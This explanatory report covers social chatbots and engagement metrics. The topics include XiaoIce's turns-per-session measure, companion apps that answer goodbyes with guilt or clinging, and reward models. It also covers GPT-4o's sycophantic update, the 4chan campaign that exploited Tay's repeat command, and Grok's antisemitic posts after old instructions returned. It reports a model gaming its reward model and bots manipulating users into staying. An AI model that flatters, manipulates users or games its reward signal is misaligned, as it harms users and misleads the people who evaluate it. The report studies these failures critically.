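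Nishikawa and Shirai observed that customers knew Akiko was a corporate character but still seemed to take the messages as coming from a shop assistant instead of the company. They counted this as an advantage, but it is a risk for the customer, because people judge a recommendation partly by who is making it. Labelling Akiko as a Lawson character evidently did not prevent this. When a friendly bot sends a sponsored message, users need to know at that moment that someone has paid for it.

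### What people said to female bots

Many of Rinna's users were abusive. Wu and colleagues listed the 30 phrases people sent most often, the most common being "yeah". Two spellings of the command "die" together appeared 56% as often as "yeah", and two spellings of "like" or "love" appeared 21% as often. The list also included two slang words for genitals. Some of this was probably teenage banter, and the team classified about three times as many users as positive towards Rinna as negative. They took the frequent "die" as a sign that they needed to improve user satisfaction, and so treated abuse of a schoolgirl character as dissatisfaction with the service.

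Task assistants with female voices received similar messages. In 2017 a Quartz reporter sent sexual insults, comments and demands to Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Home and sorted the replies. Nextgov's *We Tested Bots Like Siri and Alexa* (2017) reports that the assistants mostly evaded the remarks, sometimes thanked the user or flirted, and rarely said that a remark was inappropriate. Google Home didn't understand most of the remarks.

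Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018), in *#MeToo Alexa*, studied the problem more systematically. They had worked on an entry for Amazon's Alexa Prize, and the New Statesman reports that the severity of the abuse it received came as a surprise. They wrote 35 typical messages in four categories: questions about the bot's gender and sexuality, sexual comments, sexual insults, and sexual demands. They sent these to commercial assistants, older chatbots that followed written rules, and bots that had learned to talk from data.

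The commercial assistants mostly avoided answering. The bots that had learned from data often made little sense, and some of their replies could be read as flirting, while others attacked the user in return. Cercas Curry and Rieser had trained one of these bots themselves on text without offensive language, and it behaved the same way, so they concluded that biased data was not the cause. The reason may be that the meaning of a harmless sentence changes with context. "Sure, I'd love to" is a polite answer to an invitation to the cinema but a bad one to a sexual demand, so a developer cannot prevent such replies by cleaning the text in advance.

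UNESCO and its partners in the EQUALS network brought the subject to a wider public with *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019). The title was Siri's reply to a sexist insult. By April 2019, Apple had changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that", which the report still considered submissive. The report gave a conservative estimate that 5% of interactions with assistants were sexually explicit, according to Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases*. It advised companies to stop making assistants female by default and to program them to discourage gendered insults, according to UN News' *Are robots sexist?*.

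Amazon had already made Alexa less accommodating. The Next Web's *Alexa needs to shut down sexual harassment by shutting down* (2018) welcomed the change but argued that Alexa should refuse to serve people who harassed it.

These findings are good evidence that abuse was common and that the bots handled it badly, but much weaker evidence that the female voices caused the abuse. To show that, researchers would have had to give the same bot a male voice and compare the messages it received, which neither the Quartz reporter nor Cercas Curry and Rieser did. Nor did they check whether users later became ruder to women. A company could still write a better reply without answering either question, simply by letting the character object to an insult.

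XiaoIce's persona had been a teenage girl for four years when Zhou and colleagues cited Cercas Curry and Rieser's work in discussing the ethical questions that a persona's designers should consider.

### Who chooses now

Some companies still choose a young woman. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added a companion called Ani to its Grok app. Ani is an anime-style character with blonde pigtails and a short black dress. xAI's instructions to the model, which soon became public, set Ani's age at 22 and told the model to act as a jealous girlfriend deeply in love with the user. The app also kept a score of Ani's affection, and users who raised it could unlock more revealing clothes. xAI soon added a male companion, Valentine, who was also a romantic character.

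xAI made Ani a girlfriend because it expected people to want one. No technical limit forced this choice, since xAI could have described any adult to its model in a few paragraphs. The designers also chose Ani's jealousy and her affection score.

Character.AI lets anyone create a character by writing its name, description and first message, then publish it for others to talk to. These characters are far more varied than Microsoft's handful of personas, and include teachers, villains, celebrities and a great many boyfriends and girlfriends. But the company still influences which characters people meet by deciding which to allow and recommend. If it recommends the characters that people talk to most, users will write more of that kind.

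A catalogue this open is also hard to keep suitable for children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described a girl who got an iPhone for her 11th birthday and became quiet and withdrawn over the following summer, before her mother found her AI chat logs. The story shows how little a parent may know about the characters a child is talking to, though one family's experience can't establish what caused the change. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18.

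Most general assistants have avoided such characters. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no human age or sex by default, and Microsoft gave Copilot a cartoon blob called Mico as its face in 2025. This is close to what UNESCO recommended, although a voice can bring back the persona of a young woman. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, after the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like her. Johansson had played the operating system that a lonely man falls in love with in the film *Her*. Designers can avoid a female default by offering several voices and asking the user to pick one, as Apple has done with Siri in English since 2021.

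Selling inside conversations has also returned. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States. It labeled them, placed them below the answers, and said they would not influence what ChatGPT wrote. This is an improvement on Rinna's coupon, which the character itself recommended. Anthropic announced the same month that it would keep ads out of Claude.

The separation is harder to maintain in a companion product, where the character itself may be what the company is selling. York University's *Is Artificial Intelligence Perpetuating Social Anxiety and Loneliness?* (2025) describes a preprint by a researcher named Zhang, who criticised Replika for enticing users to buy their companion a necklace or subscribe to the paid version. It is unclear how often this happened. Unlike the biscuit that Rinna's users received, a necklace for a Replika has value only because of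 the user's feelings for the character, so the company earns more if those feelings are stronger.

### Should adults be able to choose a romantic character?

Adults already read romance novels and play dating games without companies asking them to justify it. Unlike these, a romantic chatbot can respond to the person using it. A widower may want affection without looking for a new partner, and someone unsure of their sexuality may want to try out a conversation in private. If they know they are talking to a machine and like it, a company needs a good reason to stop them.

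A ban on romance would also be hard to enforce. Microsoft offered Rinna as a schoolgirl to chat with, and within a week some users were treating it as their girlfriend. Zhou and colleagues published a conversation in which a woman told XiaoIce that she thought she was falling in love with it. A language model can play a lover at a user's request even if its maker never planned for this. A company that offers romance openly can at least check users' ages, explain what the character is and test how it behaves, while a company that insists its character is only a friend has little reason to do any of this.

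The first objection is that a company controls the partner. It writes the character, can see what makes the user stay and earns money when they do. Unlike a novel, the character can also act jealous when the user leaves. The user may have agreed freely on the first day, but attachment makes it harder to turn down a higher price or to leave (a later section covers the evidence on dependence). Another worry is what people learn from a young woman who welcomes every approach and never gets tired of them. The harassment studies make this worry reasonable, though they did not test it.

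Most of these objections are to how companies use the romance. Adults should be able to choose a romantic character, including its sex and manner, instead of getting a 22-year-old woman by default. Companies should not script jealousy, reward affection with unlockable extras or let a romantic character recommend products. The character should be able to object to abuse, as a person would.

An AI companion should also clearly be an adult, in its behaviour as well as its stated age. Rinna was supposed to be about 16. Its developers knew by early 2016 that users were sending it sexual slang and calling it their girlfriend, but the character remained a high school student for another three years.

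## What did Microsoft's engagement measure reward?

Microsoft's main measure of success for XiaoIce was conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns in a conversation between a user and the bot. It rewarded long conversations, including those that kept a user up half the night, and a user who left satisfied after three turns lowered the average. Companies have since trained language models on similar signals, and also on users' ratings, which cause a different problem.

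### Turns as the reward

CPS is the average number of turns per session. In its published conversations, Microsoft numbers a user's message and the bot's answer together as one turn.

Shum and colleagues set a different target number of turns for each kind of system. A web search should take one turn, a request to a personal assistant one to three, a customer service call or travel booking three to seven, and a conversation with a social chatbot more than ten. A search engine that needs a second turn has failed, but the designers of a social chatbot want to "keep users continuously engaged if possible".

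Zhou and colleagues describe social chat as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices made one after another. At each turn, the bot observes the state of the conversation, chooses a skill or a reply, and receives a reward that depends on the user's response. This repeats until the conversation ends. The aim is to find the policy (the rule for choosing) that collects the most reward, which they equate with expected CPS. If every turn is worth one point, a conversation of T turns earns T points, and the best policy is

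π* = argmax E[T | π]

or, in words, the policy π under which conversations last longest on average. A reply that settles the user's problem and lets them go earns one point. A reply that leaves the problem open and draws ten more messages earns eleven.

Zhou and colleagues used the model to guide XiaoIce's design and left the joint training of all its parts to future work. In practice, the developers tried out changes on users and kept those that worked.

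But the length of conversations did affect the training data. Microsoft trained XiaoIce's ranker on replies rated from 0 to 2, based partly on whether they were likely to end the conversation, keep it going or drive it forward. For comments on users' photographs, Microsoft calculated the ratings from logs of how often users followed up on a comment. In one example, a tourist poses as if propping up the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A comment that names the tower is rated 1, and "Should I help hold it?" is rated 2.

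### What moved the number

CPS rose quickly in XiaoIce's first two years and then stopped rising:

| Generation | CPS | "Active users" | Some of the additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (May 2014) | 5 | 2.9 million | text chat with retrieved replies |
| 2 (July 2014) | 7 | 5 million | answers from Bing, more platforms |
| 3 (August 2015) | 19 | 20 million | images, voice |
| 4 (August 2016) | 23 | 150 million | special chat modes for music and films |
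| 5 (August 2017) | 23 | 500 million | neural network replies, phone-style voice calls |
| 6 (July 2018) | 23 | 660 million | new empathy models, control of household devices |

The largest jump, from 7 to 19, came while XiaoIce was gaining voice, images, a Japanese version and 15 million subscribers, so the table cannot show which of these made sessions longer. The figure then stayed at 23 for the last three generations, which Zhou and colleagues count as a success because many of the skills they added in those years shorten conversations.

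They also compare XiaoIce's 23 with scores for other systems and for human conversation. Digital assistants scored 1 to 3, which is what Shum and colleagues think an assistant should score. The latest bots in Amazon's Alexa Prize averaged 14.6. Human conversations averaged 9, according to a user study by the XiaoIce team, but Zhou and colleagues do not say who took part, what they talked about or when a session counted as over. Two friends who message each other on and off all day might have one long session or twenty short ones, depending on how long a pause ends a session. The claim that XiaoIce outdid human conversation is therefore poorly supported.

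A/B tests are better evidence than the table, because they give two versions of a product to separate groups of users over the same period. Microsoft reported four for XiaoIce:

- The topic manager, which changes the subject when a conversation stalls, added 0.5 turns to the CPS of open conversation over a month.
- Two new sources of replies, the neural network and the database of lectures and news quotations, together added another 0.5 turns in two weeks.
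- Comments on images doubled the CPS of conversations that contained images.
- The empathy module, which labels the user's mood and sets the tone of the reply, made no significant difference to CPS. In a three-month test on Weibo, however, the number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million.

Zhou and colleagues called the empathy module the most important feature of the sixth generation, yet their main measure showed no effect from it. People may have liked the more empathetic bot and recommended it to friends without talking longer in each session. Zhou and colleagues also do not report how many users the version without the module gained over the same three months, so some of the tenfold growth could have come from publicity or from Weibo itself.

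Microsoft also published figures for its chatbots' longest conversations. The record in China was 29 hours and 33 minutes, with 7,151 turns. Rinna's record in Japan was 17 hours and 7 minutes, Zo's in the United States was 23 hours and 43 minutes, and one voice conversation with XiaoIce lasted just over six hours. The developers checked that the users were people, not bots. Shum and colleagues took such sessions as a sign of XiaoIce's value in people's daily lives. But unless several people shared the account, the user in the Chinese record missed a night's sleep to keep up a rate of about four turns a minute. Zhou and colleagues saw a health risk in such sessions and mentioned a 30-minute timeout, but the 7,151-turn session added as much to the total as 311 average sessions.

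### Can averaging over months prevent gaming?

The XiaoIce team knew that a bot could inflate its CPS with evasive replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which often get another message out of the user. Zhou and colleagues answered that they measured CPS over one to six months and across millions of users. They argued that a bot that kept giving bland replies would do worse in the long run because few people would want to talk to it again.

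A simple example shows what the average leaves out. Suppose someone exchanges 60 turns with XiaoIce in a month:

| How the 60 turns are spread | CPS |
|---|---|
| One session | 60 |
| One session with a forced break halfway | 30 |
| Three sessions | 20 |
| Ten sessions | 6 |

The person who comes back ten times gets the lowest score, despite arguably having formed the most lasting habit of talking to XiaoIce, which was the developers' stated goal. Measuring over a longer period does not help, because six such months still average 6. The forced break sensibly protects someone who has been talking for hours, but it halves the score whether or not the user returns to finish the conversation.

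A bot can even raise its CPS by driving people away. If ten users each have 50 sessions over six months, and nine of them chat for 4 turns per session while the tenth chats for 40, they produce 3,800 turns in 500 sessions, a CPS of 7.6. If the nine instead get annoyed and leave after their first session, the total falls to 2,036 turns in 59 sessions, and CPS rises to 34.5. People who leave stop contributing sessions, so the average increasingly reflects the heaviest users.

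Averaging CPS over months detects boredom when bored users stay, because their later sessions get shorter. For users who leave, Microsoft relied on its second measure, the number of active users. But that number counted subscribers. If someone stopped talking to XiaoIce without unsubscribing, neither measure would have shown the loss, because that person had no new sessions to lower CPS and still counted as active.

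### When the user says goodnight

In the conversation about the singer Ashin, XiaoIce kept the user talking for nine more turns after he wrote "Okay, I am going to bed". Zhou and colleagues credit the topic manager, explaining that XiaoIce had detected that he was about to end the conversation and so moved to a related topic, one of Ashin's songs. It also offered to tell him when concert tickets went on sale. He liked the song and saved it, so the extra turns did him no obvious harm.

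Other users had more trouble ending the conversation. One woman, exhausted from waiting for a late train, began by wishing XiaoIce good night. "But I am not sleepy yet," it answered. When she wrote "Seriously, good night" a few messages later, it replied that it was almost time to say good morning. They went on to talk about loneliness and her love life, and she went to bed after 34 turns. Shum and colleagues, who also discuss this conversation, write that it took place after midnight and lasted 31 minutes, and that she felt much better at the end. When another woman wished XiaoIce sweet dreams, it said good night and then added, "Oh, right, do you know that controlling your dream can help you relax?" Later she said she was going to sleep, and it told her that it was too cold to sleep.

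XiaoIce could produce these replies without a plan, because it mostly reused sentences from earlier conversations, and friends do tease each other like this at bedtime. But its raters gave the highest marks to replies that drove the conversation forward, and its developers looked for higher CPS, so the ratings and the metric did little to favour a plain "good night".

Today's companion products often answer a goodbye in the same way. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say something like "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand:

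| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the five commercial apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was the exception. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. In about one in eight manipulative replies, the character tried to hold the user back, for example by grabbing their arm.

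De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether these replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, then choose a farewell to send. Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. After the friendly goodbye, they sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent an average of 3.6 and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four replies had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the friendly goodbye.

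Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the additional messages after each of the five replies. People did not stay because they were having fun. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite. One reassured the pleading bot and told it to take care of itself.

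A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not depend on a long relationship. In a third, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Begging and grabbing raised the average from 46 to 70 or more on a 100-point scale. The "one more thing" reply, the most effective tactic, made no significant difference, so a company could use it without much risk of losing customers. XiaoIce's remark about controlling dreams has almost the same form as that reply.

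The participants were paid and had not talked to Jessie before, so the experiments do not show how someone would react to a companion they had used for two years. The audit also does not establish why characters produce clingy lines. De Freitas and colleagues tested popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai. On platforms where users write the characters, some may be clingy because their creators wanted a jealous boyfriend. A language model can also pick up clingy lines from fiction. Whatever the source, a company that earns more when people stay longer has little incentive to remove them.

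### Language models trained to keep people talking

XiaoIce's developers had to find out by trial and error what made conversations longer. With a language model, a company can use conversation length directly in training. Chai, one of the audited apps, did this early on. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started from GPT-J, a small language model by today's standards, which they had trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. The model wrote four replies to each message. A second network, the reward model, scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring reply.

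The reward model learned from what millions of users did, without anyone having to rate the replies. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user kept writing after it. In another, it counted as good if the user did not press the button for a different reply. A third version required both. Chai gave each version to its own group of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days and compared them with a group that had no reward model:

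| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

This directly tests the assumption behind CPS that longer conversations indicate a lasting relationship. Rewarding continued conversation brought more people back, but rewarding replies that users were content with brought back about twice as many extra users while hardly lengthening conversations. A company choosing among the three by conversation length would have picked the worst one for keeping its users. The retention figures are uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the gap.

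Two years later, Chai had the lowest share of manipulative replies to goodbyes among the five commercial apps. This suggests that training for engagement does not always produce a clingy companion, though Chai may have changed its methods by then.

The most detailed recent account comes from Meta, which lets people create and share AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the language model behind these characters, starting from Llama 3.1. They write that they optimised the models "directly for product engagement metrics", and they use two such metrics, breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of a week's measured periods in which a user engaged with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Using both fixes one fault of CPS, because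 breadth falls when people leave.

Since a model cannot learn directly from a statistic about a whole week, Meta trained reward models to stand in for it. The main one learned from paid annotators, who compared two replies to the same conversation and picked the more engaging. If x is the conversation, y₁ the reply they chose and y₂ the one they rejected, training minimises

L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

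where r is the score that the reward model gives a reply and σ is the sigmoid function. The loss L shrinks as the chosen reply scores further above the rejected one. Meta also trained smaller models to predict what users would do next. It kept two of these, which predicted whether the user would write again within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and used them to select replies for further training.

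Meta released eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025 and tested each on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of them increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Letting characters send pictures without being asked was one feature that helped.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, a higher rate than for any successful version, but depth fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to score well on the reward model instead of pleasing users, and one symptom was a surge in emojis. Meta then made it a rule to keep this rate below 65%, and engagement recovered.

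The repair brought the model back in line with engagement, but engagement may not match what is good for the user. Nie and colleagues tracked preachy answers, needless refusals, repeated phrases and rule-breaking by characters, and ran safety checks. They report no measure of flattery, of how users felt after a week, or of whether characters let users end a conversation. A seven-day test would also miss most harm from a habit that takes months to form.

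### Training on approval

General assistants have had more trouble with ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

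OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full explanation of the sycophancy in its April update to ChatGPT. In post-training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal favoured agreement. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes such as those to memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change, so the thumbs signal is a likely but unproven cause.

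The same kind of signal then helped the model pass the company's checks. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because of the users' response. It later said this was "the wrong call". Users' approval is a poor way to find faults in a model that has learned to please them.

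OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests look good. This is an improvement because a tester's judgement can now outweigh a favourable number. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Microsoft had also defended CPS by pointing to the long term. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period catches flattery that users grow tired of, but it may miss flattery that some people enjoy for years.

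### Time and ratings

Rewarding a chatbot for time leads to different faults than rewarding it for approval. If it is rewarded for each extra turn, the incentive to keep users talking is strongest when they want to leave, and how they feel about staying does not affect the reward. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, some people answered the grabbing bot with messages like "Are you threatening me?", and each of these would have raised its CPS. A chatbot rewarded for thumbs-up ratings gains nothing by delaying a goodbye, but it does gain by agreeing with a bad plan.

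Chai's experiments also suggest that users' ratings and conversation length are largely separate signals. Users gave four stars, the top rating, to 84% of the replies they rated. When Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model to aim for four stars, conversations grew by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. A reward model that avoided one-star replies lengthened conversations by 8.7%.

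Fixing one of these faults may therefore leave the other in place, so developers need to test for each separately. A companion that never begs its user to stay can still tell them that all their friends are wrong. An assistant can also correct its users but end each answer with a question designed to get another message.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI writes that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This is a better goal than CPS, because an assistant that solves a problem in two turns can do well on it. But this is the company's description of its own aims, and return visits are ambiguous. Someone may come back every day because ChatGPT helps with their work or because they have stopped calling their friends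 (a later section covers the evidence on dependence).

To tell these apart, a company would have to compare randomly chosen groups over months instead of a week, and ask people some time after the conversation whether they were glad they had spent the time. The farewell test is much easier to run. Before releasing a character, a developer can say goodbye to it 200 times and count how often it tries to make the user stay, which Flourish never did when tested.

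## Why did Tay fail within a day, and could it happen to a language model?

Tay failed because Microsoft let strangers put words into Tay's public posts without checking them. The simplest way to do this was a built-in command that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed. A language model can fail in much the same way without such a command. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on X (formerly Twitter) after an update restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts it was answering.

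### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 with the tweet "hellooooooo world!!!" The bot told jokes, shared horoscopes, played games and commented on the selfies people sent it. Fortune (2016) reported that day that Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its speech to each person. One of its developers told BuzzFeed that the more people talked to Tay, the better it would get at speaking to them appropriately. By 24 March, when Walker (2016) quoted this remark, Tay was already offline.

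A few hours after the launch, someone posted a link to Tay's account on 4chan, a message board known for pranks and provocation. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), the post urged people to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Users of 4chan and a similar board, 8chan, also told each other how to make Tay repeat offensive statements. Tay soon praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust. It also insulted Zoë Quinn, a game developer whom online harassers had targeted before. Quinn tweeted that designers have failed if they don't ask themselves how their work could be used to hurt someone.

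Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) puts its output at more than 93,000 tweets, about 97 a minute. Other counts are as high as 96,000, perhaps because Microsoft deleted some of the worst tweets.

Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. It first said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns", then blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that a coordinated attack had exploited "a vulnerability in Tay", called the failure to prepare for it a critical oversight, and took full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

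On 30 March Tay came back by accident. It tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest..." over and over, and said that it was smoking cannabis in front of the police. Meyer (2016) wrote in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* that the bot seemed to be stuck in a loop and talking to itself. Microsoft soon made the account private again and, according to The Independent's *TayTweets*, explained that it had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing. Trolls could not have caused this second failure, because Microsoft itself had let a test version post to the same public account just after apologising for the first.

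### What Microsoft never explained

Tay's repeat command is well documented. James Vincent of The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed (reprinted in Mind Matters, 2018). In a screenshot that left out the user's request, a copied sentence looked like Tay's own opinion.

But some offensive replies were not copies. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) describes how its reporter teased Tay about failing to say which of two singers it preferred, and received a tweet about Taylor Swift and rape.

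IEEE Spectrum took the Gervais reply as proof that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. That may be right, but the reply could also have come from material Microsoft had collected before the launch. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) pointed out that Microsoft described this material only as anonymised "public data". Tay was built on XiaoIce's technology, which searched stored conversations for replies, and a large collection of online conversations is likely to contain jokes about Hitler.

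Nobody outside Microsoft knows how much Tay learned from users in the 16 hours it was online, so the popular story that Twitter taught an inoffensive bot to be racist in a day is partly a guess. Microsoft could have settled this by putting the same harmless questions to the launch version and the version it shut down, but it never published such a comparison.

Microsoft never identified the vulnerability. The repeat command is the most likely candidate, but "commenting skills" could also refer to Tay's comments on pictures, which users exploited to get remarks about Hitler.

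Accounts of Tay's filters conflict. Microsoft said it had "implemented a lot of filtering" and run extensive user studies with diverse groups. Fortune (2016) reported that the company apparently had no automatic filters for racist labels and common swear words. Caroline Sinders, a researcher who tested chatbots for a living, offered a way to reconcile the two accounts in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (2016). She observed that Tay had prepared replies about Eric Garner, who died after a police officer put him in a chokehold in 2014, but none for rape, domestic violence or Gamergate, an online harassment campaign aimed largely at women in gaming. Microsoft had evidently foreseen some sensitive topics and missed others.

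Lee wrote that the company had stress-tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". The user studies may have missed the problem simply because people who join a company's study usually want to help, so they are a poor guide to what a hostile crowd will do.

### Users, designers or both?

Most news stories that named a culprit blamed the users. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019), in *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, analysed 56 stories from Spanish- and English-language news sites. Of these, 40% blamed Twitter users and 17% blamed Microsoft. A third described Tay as a person or a "baby robot" that its abusers had harmed, while only 12% counted women or the ethnic and religious groups it had insulted among the victims. The researchers concluded that the press had largely adopted Microsoft's version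 of events.

There was a campaign, and the people who took part are to blame for what they wrote. But that version doesn't explain why the campaign worked so easily.

*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) argues that Microsoft was negligent. It defines learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. Developers cannot know in advance how such software will behave, but that does not excuse releasing it without first planning for surprises and limiting the damage they could do. On this view, every chatbot that learns from the public has the vulnerability that Microsoft blamed for Tay's failure.

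They propose that developers control what such software first learns from, test it for longer than ordinary software, admit what they don't know about it, and submit it to something like the review boards that approve university experiments on people. They also say Microsoft's staff should have screened Tay's tweets during its first day, so that the public wouldn't see the offensive ones and the attackers wouldn't know whether they had succeeded.

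At 97 tweets a minute and five seconds per tweet, about eight people working at once could have checked everything Tay posted, and Microsoft could also have made Tay post more slowly. The argument is weaker where it relies on learning. A bot that repeats text on command doesn't need to learn anything, and an ordinary tester could have found the danger in a few minutes. This strengthens the case against Microsoft, since the company can't claim that the behaviour was unpredictable.

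Sinders reached the same conclusion the day after the launch, writing that a bot that can be taught to be racist has "a design flaw". In her view, people try to break a new bot to see where it stops working, just as they run into walls in video games. Microsoft had released Tay on a platform with a long history of harassment and apparently assumed that people would be polite.

Neff and Nagy explain what happened to Tay as "symbiotic agency", meaning that a bot's behaviour comes from its software and its users together, and depends partly on what users imagine the bot to be. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016, and both read them for recurring themes. Some users saw Tay as a victim that had merely "held up a mirror" to society, while others saw it as a threat and compared it with the murderous machines of the *Terminator*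 films. Microsoft had designed Tay as entertainment for young people, but many users treated it as a measure of what society was really like.

This study is good evidence of how people understood Tay, but it can't show how the software produced any particular reply. Neff and Nagy say they did not aim to explain why Tay became antisocial, and they don't report how common each theme was. Their practical point is still useful, because a company that considers only its bot's intended purpose will miss other ways strangers decide to use it.

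Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues consider everyone who took part responsible, but hold only Microsoft accountable, meaning that it had to answer for the outcome and keep it from happening again. This seems right, because only Microsoft could have removed the repeat command, slowed the account down or launched Tay somewhere else.

### Why XiaoIce and Rinna had not failed this way

XiaoIce's success in China gave Microsoft reason to feel confident about Tay. Lee wrote that Tay was a first attempt to find out whether a similar bot would be as captivating "in a radically different cultural environment". The two bots differed in much more than their users' culture.

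New America's essay points out that speech is more restricted in China. Censorship probably helped XiaoIce by removing political material from the websites that supplied its sentences and by making users more careful about what they wrote. But censorship can't explain why Rinna had been talking to people in Japan since the previous summer without a comparable scandal.

Many of Rinna's users were abusive, as Tay's were, and Rinna had also chatted about Hitler. The difference was that Rinna's conversations took place mostly on LINE, where an ugly reply reached one person or a group of friends. Neff and Nagy likewise note that XiaoIce ran on less public networks. On Twitter, anyone could watch Tay respond to an insult and try to outdo it, so each success attracted more people.

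Being on a public network doesn't fully explain Tay's failure, because XiaoIce also ran on one, Weibo, which is much like Twitter. But XiaoIce's developers filtered sentences before adding them to its database, and by March 2016, when Tay was released to the public all at once, they had spent nearly two years correcting XiaoIce's mistakes.

Nobody has tested these explanations separately. The public setting and the repeat command probably contributed most to Tay's failure, since they gave a crowd a reason to attack and an easy way to succeed. XiaoIce and Rinna may also have given many offensive replies that never became news, because private chats leave no public record. Microsoft gave Tay's successor, Zo, filters that blocked whole topics (the next section covers what went wrong with them).

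### Grok in July 2025

xAI's Grok is a general assistant built on a large language model. On X, it also answers in public when a user mentions it in a post. On 4 July 2025 Elon Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". Four days later, it was calling itself "MechaHitler".

TIME's *Elon Musk's AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok's 'Horrific' Antisemitic Posts* (2025) describes an exchange about a post in which an account with a common Jewish surname called children killed in Texas floods "future fascists". A user asked Grok which historical figure would be best suited to deal with such posts, and Grok named Adolf Hitler. It then suggested that people with surnames like the account's were often behind "anti-white" activism. The account was apparently fake, and a real woman of the same name had to say publicly that she had nothing to do with it.

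xAI gave a far more detailed explanation than Microsoft had, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company changed some code that prepared Grok's input, and the change accidentally brought back a set of outdated instructions. It stayed live for 16 hours, the same length of time as Tay. Engineers then ran experiments to find out which lines were responsible, including ablations, in which they removed parts of the instructions and observed how the replies changed. They identified three:

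- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the response engaging and not repeat what the post had already said.

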